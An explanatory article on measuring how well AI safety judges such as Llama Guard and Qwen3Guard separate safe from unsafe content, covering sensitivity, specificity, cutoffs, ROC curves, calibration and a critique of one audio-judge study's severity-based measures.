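# Sensitivity and specificity for safety judges that output a continuous score, and choosing the operating point by cross-validation

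## What do sensitivity and specificity mean for a judge that gives a score?

A safety judge is a model that reads a prompt, a response or a whole conversation and rates how safe it is. Companies use safety judges to filter messages in live chatbots, where a rating of unsafe can block a message. Researchers run them over thousands of transcripts to measure how often a chatbot produces something harmful. Some judges are general-purpose language models given a prompt that describes the task, and others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are trained specifically for it.

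Sensitivity and specificity, long used in medicine, are the standard measures of how well a test sorts cases into two groups. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, define sensitivity as the probability of a positive result in a person who has the condition, and specificity as the probability of a negative result in a person who does not. For a safety judge, "has the condition" becomes "is unsafe". Both definitions assume a yes-or-no result, but many judges give a score.

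### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get a safety score is to prompt a model for a number. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) asked models that listen to spoken conversations for a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the safest. Other scales run in the opposite direction. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, also called FlexGuard, to write a risk score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most dangerous.

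The alternative is to look at how probable the word "unsafe" was. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a raw number, called a logit, for everything it could write next. A judge that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" therefore has a logit *z* for each of the two words, and the softmax function turns the pair into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{unsafe}})}{\exp(z_{\text{unsafe}}) + \exp(z_{\text{safe}})}$$

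If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 and the logit for "safe" is 0, the probability of "unsafe" is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. On a scale where 1 is safest, the safety score is 1 − 0.88, or 0.12. *TWGuard* (2026) uses this method to get a score from the Llama Guard design, which otherwise outputs only the word.

Papers differ on which judges allow it. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *OpenGuardrails* that Qwen3Guard, a family of judges built on the Qwen language models, does not, because it answers in structured text and its first token is only the start of a label. But Ding and colleagues computed an unsafe probability for Qwen3Guard from the logits of the answer word itself, so the difficulty seems to be knowing which part of the output to use.

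The choice between token probability and stated confidence matters. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) took both scores from the same model, QwQ-32B, by asking it for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The two scores ranked the examples in much the same order. But with false alarms limited to 1% of safe items, the token probability caught 30.6% of the unsafe ones and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. (With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, the gap nearly closed, at 16.8% against 15.5%.) The researchers attribute the stated confidence's weaker result to the coarse steps a model uses, which leave many items tied, so no threshold can separate them. The same problem could affect any judge that writes its own number, including all of Ivry and Watanabe's.

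### From scores to flags

The cutoff is the score at which an item counts as unsafe. If the score is the probability that an item is unsafe, the judge flags every item at or above the cutoff. If higher scores mean safer items, it flags every item at or below the cutoff. A judge that outputs the more likely of the words "safe" and "unsafe" is using a cutoff of 0.5, even if nobody chose it.

Once there is a cutoff, every item has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it is unsafe and whether the judge flags it. For example, we can compare two cutoffs, A and B, on 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. Cutoff B is looser, so less suspicious conversations can also trigger a flag.

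| | Cutoff A | Cutoff B (looser) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged (true positives) | 90 | 97 |
| Unsafe and not flagged (false negatives) | 10 | 3 |
| Safe and flagged (false positives) | 45 | 135 |
| Safe and not flagged (true negatives) | 855 | 765 |
| True-positive rate | 90 / 100 = 90% | 97 / 100 = 97% |
| True-negative rate | 855 / 900 = 95% | 765 / 900 = 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 45 / 900 = 5% | 135 / 900 = 15% |
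| Precision | 90 / 135 = 67% | 97 / 232 = 42% |

Sensitivity usually means the true-positive rate, which is the share of unsafe items that the judge flags. Machine-learning papers mostly call this recall. Specificity usually means the true-negative rate, which is the share of safe items that the judge does not flag. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the true-negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe.

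Going from A to B catches seven more harmful conversations but adds 90 false alarms, about 13 for each extra catch. Some trade-off like this is unavoidable whenever the two groups' scores overlap. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki give a medical example. If patients average 80 on a blood test and healthy people average 60, a cutoff of 70 misses every patient who scores below 70. Lowering the cutoff to 65 finds more patients but also sends more healthy people for treatment they don't need.

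Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends on how common unsafe items are. If we keep cutoff A and its rates but put the 100 unsafe conversations among 9,900 safe ones, the judge still catches 90 of the unsafe ones, but its 5% false-alarm rate now produces 495 false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to 15%, although the judge hasn't changed. Many test sets contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic does, so precision measured on a test set can be much higher than precision on ordinary traffic.

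It can also hide a judge that misses most of what it should flag. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation system on AI-generated images. For sexually explicit content, 98.2% of its flags were right, but it caught only 30.4% of the explicit images.

Companies tend to worry about the opposite error, flagging harmless queries. Chegini and colleagues point out that a judge that flags 10% of harmless queries blocks legitimate requests from many people, and they say deployments often need a false-alarm rate below 1%. So they report the true-positive rate at the cutoff where false alarms fall to 1%. This stricter cutoff can make a judge miss far more unsafe items. One judge, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to reason before its verdict, caught 76.9% of unsafe items at the default cutoff, with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%, but only 13.8% at a false-alarm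 rate of 1%. With the reasoning switched off, the same judge caught 40.0% at the 1% rate.

Reasoning causes this by pushing scores towards the extremes, which makes the judge's mistakes look as certain as its correct answers. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found an even more extreme case, a reasoning judge for text and images with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Moving the cutoff between 0 and 1 changes almost nothing for such a judge, so its score is in effect a yes-or-no answer.

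When the scores do spread out, the usual cutoff of 0.5 is often a bad choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of judges in Southeast Asian languages, varied the cutoff for ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B and found that F1 peaked at around 0.1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, so it is high only when both are high. When two judges are compared at 0.5, the difference in their results may reflect how well that cutoff suits each one.

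### Every cutoff at once

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a judge's performance at every cutoff. Each cutoff is a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. Cutoff A above is at (0.05, 0.90) and cutoff B is at (0.15, 0.97). A cutoff at which the judge flags nothing is in the bottom left corner, and one at which it flags everything is in the top right. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners, and a good judge's curve bulges above it towards the top left.

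The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses all this into one number. It is the chance that the judge ranks a randomly drawn unsafe item as riskier than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting half. Suppose the judge assigns unsafe probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three unsafe items, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two safe ones. It ranks five of the six pairs of one unsafe and one safe item correctly, failing only on 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

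AUC depends only on how the scores rank the examples. Squaring every probability would leave it unchanged, so a high AUC is no evidence that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm. That property is called calibration, and a judge can have either a high AUC or good calibration without the other. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest judges at telling safe from unsafe, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, the judge the paper introduces.

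The AUC also averages over cutoffs that nobody would use. In Chegini and colleagues' experiments, reasoning generally raised the AUC but did worse than no reasoning at false-alarm rates under 1%. Someone choosing a judge for a live service by AUC alone would have picked reasoning, which is the wrong mode when false alarms must be that rare.

### Detecting harm and grading it

Harm comes in degrees, but the discussion so far treats "unsafe" as one class, as do most safety evaluations, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to build a bomb. The reply might be a refusal, a discussion of why bombings are wrong, a general outline of the process, step-by-step instructions, or instructions with links to suppliers and some encouragement. A single "unsafe"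 label would not distinguish the general outline from the instructions with supplier links.

Yin and colleagues described four severity levels above a safe level 0, and tested existing judges on nearly a thousand responses labelled this way. WildGuard flagged 6.5% of responses at level 1, 50.0% at level 2, 86.0% at level 3 and 83.4% at level 4. Its overall true-positive rate of 65.2% therefore depends mostly on the mix of severities in the test set, and would be lower if the set had a larger share of mild cases.

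The unsafe probability mostly doesn't work as a severity grade. For Llama Guard 3 and another judge, MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily with severity. The BingoGuard paper also tested whether the probabilities put responses in the right order, using 279 queries that each had several responses of different severity. Llama Guard 3 got the order wrong on 56 queries and MD-Judge on 70. The paper's own judge, BingoGuard, got it wrong on 80, even though it was good at naming the severity level when asked directly. Training a judge to say "safe" or "unsafe" does not teach it to give mild harm a lower probability than severe harm, so the probability is closer to a measure of confidence in the label.

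This becomes a practical problem when two platforms disagree about what counts as unsafe. Ding and colleagues built a test set with five severity tiers and three policies. The strict policy allows only harmless content, and the loose one allows everything below the top two tiers. Even with a fresh cutoff for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on user prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one. Part of that drop occurs because unsafe items make up half of the test set under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, which lowers any judge's precision. But FlexGuard, which learned from graded scores, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3 on the same items, so the smaller share of unsafe items can't explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) had already taken a step towards grading by adding a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe,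 which a platform can count as either.

Conversely, a judge can grade correctly but detect badly. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) warns that a judge can rank chatbots correctly by safety while marking critical cases as "low" or "pass". The smallest judge in that study gave those marks to 44% of the cases that the largest judge had rated critical or high, which would be disastrous for a filter even if the ranking were good.

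### Operating points, and two words with two meanings

An operating point is a judge's balance of errors under one setting. The setting can be a cutoff, as with A and B above, or the prompt. Ivry and Watanabe gave each of their judges five different prompts, including a plain one, one that asks for step-by-step analysis and one with scored examples, and treated choosing a prompt as choosing the operating point.

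Changing a judge's prompt has less predictable effects than changing its cutoff. Changing the cutoff moves the judge along a fixed ROC curve, whereas a new prompt changes the scores and can shift the whole curve. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one test set, with reasoning on, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, which no cutoff on the old scores could have achieved.

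The setting that does best on the items used to choose it usually does so partly by luck. Cross-validation accounts for this by splitting the items into several parts, called folds, choosing the setting on all but one fold, and measuring its performance on the fold left out. Each fold is left out once, and the average result estimates how well the chosen settings do on items that weren't used to choose them.

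These terms can be confusing because papers use them differently. Ivry and Watanabe use "sensitivity" and "specificity" for two new measures that involve no cutoff. They measure how far the average safety score drops from safe conversations to each severity level, and their sensitivity is the smallest of these drops. Their specificity is the share of pairs of severity levels that the drops put in the right order. Wang and Li call the cutoff itself a "sensitivity threshold", so lowering it makes the judge more sensitive.

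From here on, Sens and Spec refer to Ivry and Watanabe's measures, and true-positive rate and true-negative rate refer to the older ones. Ivry and Watanabe report a specificity of 0.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni when it works from audio alone. If this were a true-negative rate, it would mean that the judge flags nine out of ten safe conversations. But their measure doesn't use safe conversations, and 0.1 means that the judge puts about one in ten pairs of severity levels in the right order.

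## How are sensitivity and specificity defined without a cutoff?

Sens and Spec both compare a judge's average scores at different severity levels. For a fair comparison, conversations at different levels should differ as little as possible except in how harmful they are. Real conversations rarely come in matched sets, so Ivry and Watanabe made their own.

### Building the test conversations

They started with 100 safe conversations of 3 to 10 turns from DeepDialogue, a collection of 40,150 synthetic spoken dialogues (Koudounas, La Quatra and Baralis, 2025). Pairs of language models wrote the dialogues, in turns of up to 25 words, on subjects such as cars, cooking and philosophy. A speech synthesiser then read them aloud, with a specified emotion for each turn.

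Ivry and Watanabe then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite one turn to contain a given kind and degree of harm, leaving every other turn unchanged. The synthesiser produced the new turn in the original speaker's voice, with a matching emotion chosen by GPT-4o. There are eight harm categories (hate, harassment, dangerous content, deception, violence, sexual content, self-harm, and a catch-all "overall") and five severity levels, so each turn has 40 unsafe versions. The 24,000 variants therefore come from 600 turns, an average of six per conversation, with 4,800 variants at each severity level.

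GPT-4o worked from a short description of each level:

| Level | Name | Part of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | the original conversation, unmodified |
| 1 | Very mild | "subtle hint of negativity or slight unease" |
| 2 | Mild | "slight frustration or mild complaint" |
| 3 | Moderate | "implicit threats or clear negativity" |
| 4 | Strong | "direct threats or clearly harmful intent" |
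| 5 | Severe | "explicit violence or dangerous statements" |

The bottom of this scale is very mild. Most people wouldn't call a conversation unsafe because someone in it complains. One of the five prompts instructs the judge to score "minor negative emotions expressed appropriately" between 0.75 and 0.89, a range the prompt labels safe, so a judge that barely lowers its score at level 2 may be following its instructions.

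The same five descriptions are also used for all eight categories. They suit violence and harassment, but GPT-4o had to infer what a "mild complaint" would look like in sexual content or deception. Ivry and Watanabe chose GPT-4o because, in Koudounas and colleagues' tests, its ratings of dialogue quality were close to those of human raters. That is a good reason to trust it to write a coherent turn but little evidence that it can hit a specified level of harm, so the levels needed a separate check with human raters.

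Changing one turn at a time means that a lower score can only come from that turn. The turn differs in its audio as well as its content, because it comes from a new run of the speech synthesiser. To measure the effect of resynthesis, Ivry and Watanabe resynthesised single turns of the safe conversations without changing the words. Average safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031, depending on the judge and on whether it also had a transcript. The unsafe variants presumably get the same small increase when the judge listens to them, which would make the measured drops slightly too small.

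The design is less realistic than deployment in two ways. It leaves out harm that builds up over several turns, such as gradual manipulation. Each prompt also helps the judge by listing warning signs for a harm category, such as "threats of physical harm" for violence. Ivry and Watanabe acknowledge that the relevant category may not be known in advance when a judge is deployed.

### From scores to Sens and Spec

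A judge gives each conversation *x* a safety score *y*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The calculations below are for one judge with one prompt and one kind of input (audio, transcript or both).

The first step is to average the scores at each severity level. If level *i* has $n_i$ conversations, numbered $x_1$ to $x_{n_i}$, the mean score is

$$s_i = \frac{y(x_1) + y(x_2) + \dots + y(x_{n_i})}{n_i}$$

$s_0$ is the average over the 100 safe conversations, and each of $s_1$ to $s_5$ is an average over 4,800 variants, pooled across all harm categories and turn positions.

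The second step is to subtract each mean from the safe mean, which gives the score drop:

$$\Delta_i = s_0 - s_i$$

A positive drop means that, on average, the judge rates conversations at that level as less safe than the originals. A drop of zero or less means that, on average, it doesn't detect the harm.

Sens is the smallest of the five drops:

$$\text{Sens} = \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,5\}} \Delta_i$$

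Sens can range from −1 to 1, and it is negative if the judge rates even one unsafe level as safer than the originals. In practice, it cannot exceed the safe mean, because no unsafe mean can fall below 0. This limit matters because some judges give safe conversations quite low scores. With audio and transcripts, and averaged over the five prompts, the safe mean was 0.82 for Qwen2-Audio but only 0.65 for MERaLiON, another model that accepts speech, so MERaLiON's Sens could not exceed 0.65 even if the model gave every unsafe variant a 0.

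Spec takes every pair of unsafe levels and checks whether the more severe level has the larger drop:

$$\text{Spec} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{1 \le i < j \le 5} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_j > \Delta_i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum counts the correctly ordered pairs. Five levels make ten pairs, so dividing the sum by ten gives the share of pairs that are correctly ordered.

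Spec does not depend on the safe mean $s_0$, because both drops in a pair start from it, so $\Delta_j > \Delta_i$ exactly when $s_j < s_i$. If a judge added 0.05 to its score for every unsafe variant, its Sens would fall by 0.05 and its Spec would stay the same. The boost from the speech synthesiser should therefore affect Sens but not Spec, as long as it is about equal at every level.

Sens also has a small imbalance that Spec avoids. A ten-turn conversation supplies 80 variants at each level and a three-turn one 24, but each supplies only one safe original. Long conversations therefore have more weight in the unsafe means than in the safe mean. If a judge tends to score long conversations lower regardless of content, part of every drop will be due to length.

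### Why the smallest drop?

In slides for the ICML conference, Ivry and Watanabe describe sensitivity as catching unsafe content, "especially mild cases". An average over the five levels would measure this poorly, because large drops on severe harm could offset tiny drops on mild harm.

For example, suppose judge P's score drops by 0.02, 0.05, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 at levels 1 to 5, and judge Q's drops by 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.35. P has the higher average drop (0.35 against 0.30), but its score hardly changes at the two mildest levels, while Q's drops clearly at all five. Sens is 0.02 for P and 0.25 for Q, so it ranks the judge that picks up mild harm higher.

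Whether that is the right preference depends on the scale. A judge is most likely to have its smallest drop at levels 1 and 2, which cover slight unease and mild complaints. So Sens will often measure how strongly a judge reacts to content that many platforms would allow. If the lowest level were already a clear violation, the same formula would measure something closer to what a content filter needs.

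### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives the safe conversations a mean score of 0.80, and its means at the five unsafe levels are as follows.

| Severity level | Mean score | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The smallest drop is 0.08, at level 2, so Sens is 0.08. This shows that the hardest level to detect isn't always the mildest.

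To compute Spec, we check whether the drop increases with the level in each of the ten pairs of levels. Two pairs are in the wrong order, because level 1 has a larger drop than level 2 (0.10 against 0.08) and level 4 has a larger drop than level 5 (0.40 against 0.38). The other eight are correct. Levels 3, 4 and 5 all have larger drops than levels 1 and 2 (six pairs), and levels 4 and 5 have larger drops than level 3 (two pairs). Spec is therefore 8/10, or 0.8.

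Sens and Spec can change independently. If the mean at level 2 fell from 0.72 to 0.69, its drop would be 0.11, which is larger than level 1's drop. Spec would rise to 0.9, but Sens would rise only to 0.10, the drop at level 1. If all five unsafe means fell by 0.20 instead, Sens would rise to 0.28 and Spec would stay at 0.8.

### Steps of 0.1, and what happens to ties

With ten pairs, Spec can only be a multiple of 0.1. The 0.1 reported for Qwen2.5-Omni fits, but Ivry and Watanabe also report 0.941 for a text-only LLaMA judge that read accurate transcripts, which the formula can't produce from one set of five means. That value must be an average of Spec values from several subsets of the data, and the paper doesn't specify which ones.

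The figure of 0.941 can't be a simple average over the five cross-validation folds, because that would be a multiple of 0.02. It could be an average over the 100 original conversations, which would be a multiple of 0.001.

If Spec is calculated separately for each conversation, the judge has to order the levels correctly within every conversation, with only a few dozen variants per level to average over. Noise in these smaller groups could bring the average Spec across conversations down to 0.94, even for a judge that orders the pooled means perfectly and so has a pooled Spec of 1. A Spec of 0.9 from pooled means is therefore not directly comparable to a Spec of 0.941 averaged over subsets.

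Ties count as errors because the formula requires the more severe level to have a strictly larger drop. A judge that gives every conversation the same score has five equal drops and a Spec of 0, the same as a judge that orders the levels exactly backwards. A judge that orders the levels at random would average 0.5. AUC gives half credit for ties, so the constant judge would have an AUC of 0.5.

Exact ties are unlikely between averages of thousands of varied scores, but they become likely when a judge reaches the end of its scale. If a judge gives a 0 to everything at levels 3, 4 and 5, those levels tie, three pairs count as wrong, and Spec can't be higher than 0.7. Judges that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" are especially prone to this. The benchmark *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) also tests judges by order, checking whether harmful responses get higher harm scores than harmless ones. It gives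 graded credit because many of the judges it covers may only give yes-or-no answers.

### Do people see the same order?

Spec counts a pair of variants as correct if the judge's scores rank them in the order GPT-4o was told to follow when writing them. This standard is fair only if the variants do get worse from one level to the next, so Ivry and Watanabe asked people to rate some of them.

Five raters each judged the same 160 conversations, 60 safe and 100 unsafe, with 20 at each level. They listened to the audio and read the transcripts without knowing the intended labels or which turn had changed. They first marked each conversation as safe or unsafe, then picked a harm category and a severity level for those they marked unsafe.

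The raters recognised 97.2% of the unsafe conversations, including 90% at level 1, 96% at level 2 and 100% at levels 3 to 5. They marked 15.3% of the safe conversations as unsafe, possibly because people who know they are in a safety study look harder for problems. This may also have inflated the detection rate at level 1, since a "barely noticeable" hint of negativity is easier to notice when raters are looking for it.

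The formulas for Sens and Spec work on these verdicts if "safe" counts as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. The safe mean is then 0.847, the means at levels 1 and 2 are 0.10 and 0.04, and the other three are 0. Sens is very high, at 0.75, but Spec is only 0.7, because the raters flagged everything at the top three levels and all three pairs among them are ties. These ties don't show that the raters can't tell an implicit threat from explicit violence, because yes-or-no verdicts can't express the difference. The severity ratings are therefore a better test of the order.

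Ivry and Watanabe compared those ratings with the intended levels using weighted kappa, a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating two levels off counts four times as much as a rating one level off. Kappa was 0.80 over all 160 conversations and 0.58 over those that had an unsafe intended label and that the rater also judged unsafe.

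The safe conversations raise kappa because they sit at one end of the scale and are mostly easy to place. Kappa divides the actual disagreement by the disagreement expected from unrelated ratings. If raters use each level as often as the intended labels do, including the safe conversations raises the expected squared difference from 4 to 6.7, so the same mistakes about severity lower kappa less. Spec never compares an unsafe level with a safe one, so 0.58 is the more relevant number for it.

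*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar fall in agreement for Instagram comments that five people each graded for cyberbullying. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and also has 1 as perfect and 0 as chance. Alpha was 0.32 over all the comments, most of which weren't cyberbullying. It was 0.19 for grades of mild, moderate and severe on the bullying comments that had a clear most common grade. All five people chose the same grade for 4.1% of those comments.

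Agreement was much higher in Ivry and Watanabe's study, where alpha for severity was 0.92 with the safe conversations included. One likely reason is that the raters were given, word for word, the level descriptions GPT-4o had used to write the variants. The study therefore shows that people can roughly recover the intended level when they have the scale, but it is weaker evidence that people without the scale would rank the variants the same way.

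"Roughly" means that 83.5% of the ratings on unsafe conversations were within one level of the intended one. Guessing evenly among the five levels would give 52%. Small errors seem to be usual with severity scales. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters graded chatbot responses on a five-point harm scale, and they disagreed mostly between neighbouring grades. Four of the ten pairs in Spec are neighbouring levels, and the intended order is least certain for these pairs. The only two pairs that the judge in the worked example got wrong were neighbouring. Its Spec of 0.8 could reflect mistakes by the judge, or variants at levels 1 and 2 (and at 4 and 5) that people would also find hard to rank.

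In defence of Spec, it compares averages, whose order can be reliable even when individual ratings are not. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, had four people with lived experience of disability rate 175 prompts for disability-related harm. Alpha was 0.63 for how harmful the prompts were and between 0.43 and 0.56 for three kinds of severity. Each rater's median harmfulness rating fell between 2 and 4 out of 5, yet the raters ranked the twelve categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Ivry and Watanabe average over 4,800 variants per level, so any errors GPT-4o made by writing variants a little too mild or too harsh should mostly cancel out.

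Averaging wouldn't remove an error that GPT-4o made consistently, for example if its "strong" and "severe" variants were equally bad. The human ratings provide slight evidence of a consistent difference from the intended labels. When Ivry and Watanabe added the labels as a sixth rater, alpha for severity fell from 0.92 to 0.88, so the raters agreed with one another more than with the labels. Some of the drop may come from safe conversations that several raters marked as unsafe, because both figures include the safe items.

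A more direct check would be to show people two variants from different levels and ask which is worse, since Spec is based on the same comparison. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, did this with 30 pairs of hazards from four severity levels. People agreed with the benchmark's order for 28 of the 30 pairs. GPT-5.2 judged every pair of hazards from different levels and agreed with the benchmark's order on 84% of them. The same test on neighbouring levels of Ivry and Watanabe's scale would help show whether a judge that reverses levels 4 and 5 is making a mistake.

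## What do these two measures miss?

Sens and Spec compare a judge's average scores, but a filter classifies each conversation by whether its score is above or below a cutoff. A judge can therefore do well on Sens or Spec and badly on the usual true positive and true negative rates, or the reverse.

### A perfect Spec with every safe item flagged

Suppose a judge gives every safe conversation a score of 0.30, and gives conversations at levels 1 to 5 scores of 0.29, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25. The drop from the safe score grows with each level, so Spec is 1. But a platform that flags scores at or below 0.5 would flag every conversation, giving a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 0%. If all six scores were 0.65 higher, from 0.95 down to 0.90, Spec would still be 1 but the platform would flag nothing.

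Sens is 0.01 in both cases. Neither measure depends on how strict the judge is overall, because adding the same amount to every score raises the safe mean and the unsafe means equally, leaving the drops between them unchanged.

Real judges differ greatly in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models as markers of exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model marked 30 points above the human level, and the strictest marked 189 points below it. On another set of essays, trained human markers differed in strictness by at most 1% of the score range, while the models differed by 15% to 33%. Rank correlations cannot show these differences, according to the study, because they ignore where on the scale the scores lie.

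*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, compared a judge's scores with those of three experts in chemical and biological safety on 50 "defense" transcripts and 50 "harm" responses. The judge ranked the items much as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher. On the defense transcripts, it was most lenient with those the experts considered most unsafe. A cutoff that worked well on the experts' scores could let many of those through if applied to the judge's scores.

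A judge with a Sens of only 0.01 can still separate safe from unsafe perfectly if we move the cutoff, as a cutoff of 0.295 would in the first example. Sens partly measures how much of the scale a judge uses. If we replace each score *y* with 10*y* − 2.25, the six scores become 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and Sens rises from 0.01 to 0.10. But with the cutoff moved to 0.70, the judge makes the same decisions as it did with the original scores and a cutoff of 0.295, and the AUC doesn't change.

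Strictness is therefore mainly a problem when someone fixes the cutoff in advance or reuses one from another judge. A cutoff of 0.7 is below Qwen2-Audio's average score for safe conversations (0.82) but above MERaLiON's (0.65). Ivry and Watanabe acknowledge that their single score may not suit "binary allow/block decisions with calibrated thresholds".

### The same drop with different error rates

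Moving the cutoff helps much less when a judge's scores for similar conversations vary widely. Take two judges that both average 0.80 on safe conversations and 0.70 at level 1, so both have a drop of 0.10. The steady judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 around each mean, and the erratic judge's scores have one of 0.20. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a cutoff *c* gives

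$$\text{true-positive rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{c - 0.70}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{c - 0.80}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

| | Steady judge (σ = 0.05) | Erratic judge (σ = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop at level 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Level-1 items caught at a cutoff of 0.75 | 84% | 60% |
| False alarms at a cutoff of 0.75 | 16% | 40% |
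| AUC, level 1 against safe | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Level-1 items caught with false alarms held to 1% | 37% | 3% |

(A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.20 puts some scores above 1, so the erratic judge's figures are approximate.)

If level 1 has the smallest drop, Sens is 0.10 for both judges, although the steady judge is a usable filter and the erratic one is close to guessing. A simple correction is to divide the drop by the standard deviation, which gives 2 for the steady judge and 0.5 for the erratic one. This also removes the effect of stretching the scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the drop and the standard deviation by 10.

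Part of the spread comes from judges giving the same response different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate the same response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common one. With the usual random sampling of words turned off, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own grade only 41% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always did (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, 2026). Neither study was about safety scores, but in both the judges wrote their score as a number, as they did in Ivry and Watanabe's study. Real differences between conversations at the same severity level also widen the spread.

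Individual scores can vary widely even when the confidence interval for their average is narrow. Ivry and Watanabe report a Sens of 0.457 for the text-only LLaMA judge, with a 95% interval from 0.436 to 0.480. That interval measures the uncertainty in an average, which shrinks as the number of conversations grows. The number of errors a filter makes depends on the spread of individual scores, which does not shrink.

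Averages can also hide a judge's failure on a whole category of harm, because each level's mean pools eight categories of equal size. If the level-1 drop were 0.20 in seven categories and −0.02 for deception, the pooled drop would still be 0.17. Ivry and Watanabe found categories with a Sens near or below zero, including deception when the judges had only transcripts, and they recommend checking each category separately.

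Sens also varies with the position of the harmful turn. The LLaMA judge's Sens differed by 0.31 on average between conversations with the harm in the last turn and those with it in the first, which is large compared with an overall Sens of 0.457.

### Spec is a rank correlation on five numbers

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

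Spec is the same measure on a different scale. The two rankings are the severity levels and their score drops, which give ten pairs. Let *C* be the number of pairs in the right order and *D* the number in the wrong order. Without ties, *D* = 10 − *C*, so

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{10} = \frac{2C - 10}{10} = 2\,\text{Spec} - 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \text{Spec} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

Without ties, Spec equals (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 corresponds to a Spec of 0.8, and a tau of 0 to a Spec of 0.5. Each tied pair lowers Spec by 0.05 from this value, because tau treats a tie as neutral while Spec gives it no credit. The human raters' yes-or-no verdicts have three ties and a tau of 0.7, so their Spec is 0.7 instead of the 0.85 given by the formula.

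With only ten pairs, a judge can score well by luck. Five levels can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of these give a Spec of 0.8 or more, so a judge that ordered the levels at random would reach 0.8 about 12% of the time and a perfect 1.0 less than 1% of the time.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had a similar limitation with nine AI systems, which make 36 pairs. Two judges' rankings had a tau of 0.889 with the human ranking and two others had 0.667, a difference of four pairs. The study also simulated judges that made random errors at the same rate as the real ones. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range, so the rankings could not show whether the judges' disagreements with people were systematic. Spec has the same weakness, with fewer pairs. A Spec of 0.8 doesn't show whether a judge consistently misgrades one kind of harm or makes errors at random.

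A correlation over single conversations would be far more informative. Suppose the steady and the erratic judge both have means that fall by 0.10 per level, from 0.70 at level 1 to 0.30 at level 5, so both have a Spec of 1. If we draw one conversation from each of two different unsafe levels, the steady judge gives the worse one a lower score 97% of the time, while the erratic judge does so 75% of the time. For neighbouring levels, the figures are 92% and 64%.

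*SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms in chatbot responses, found this kind of gap between averages and single items. Its judges agreed only moderately on which prompts had led to the most harmful responses, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed stable when the researchers left out any one judge. Such averages are reliable enough for judging which chatbot is safer, but a reviewer deciding which of two conversations to read first needs accurate individual scores.

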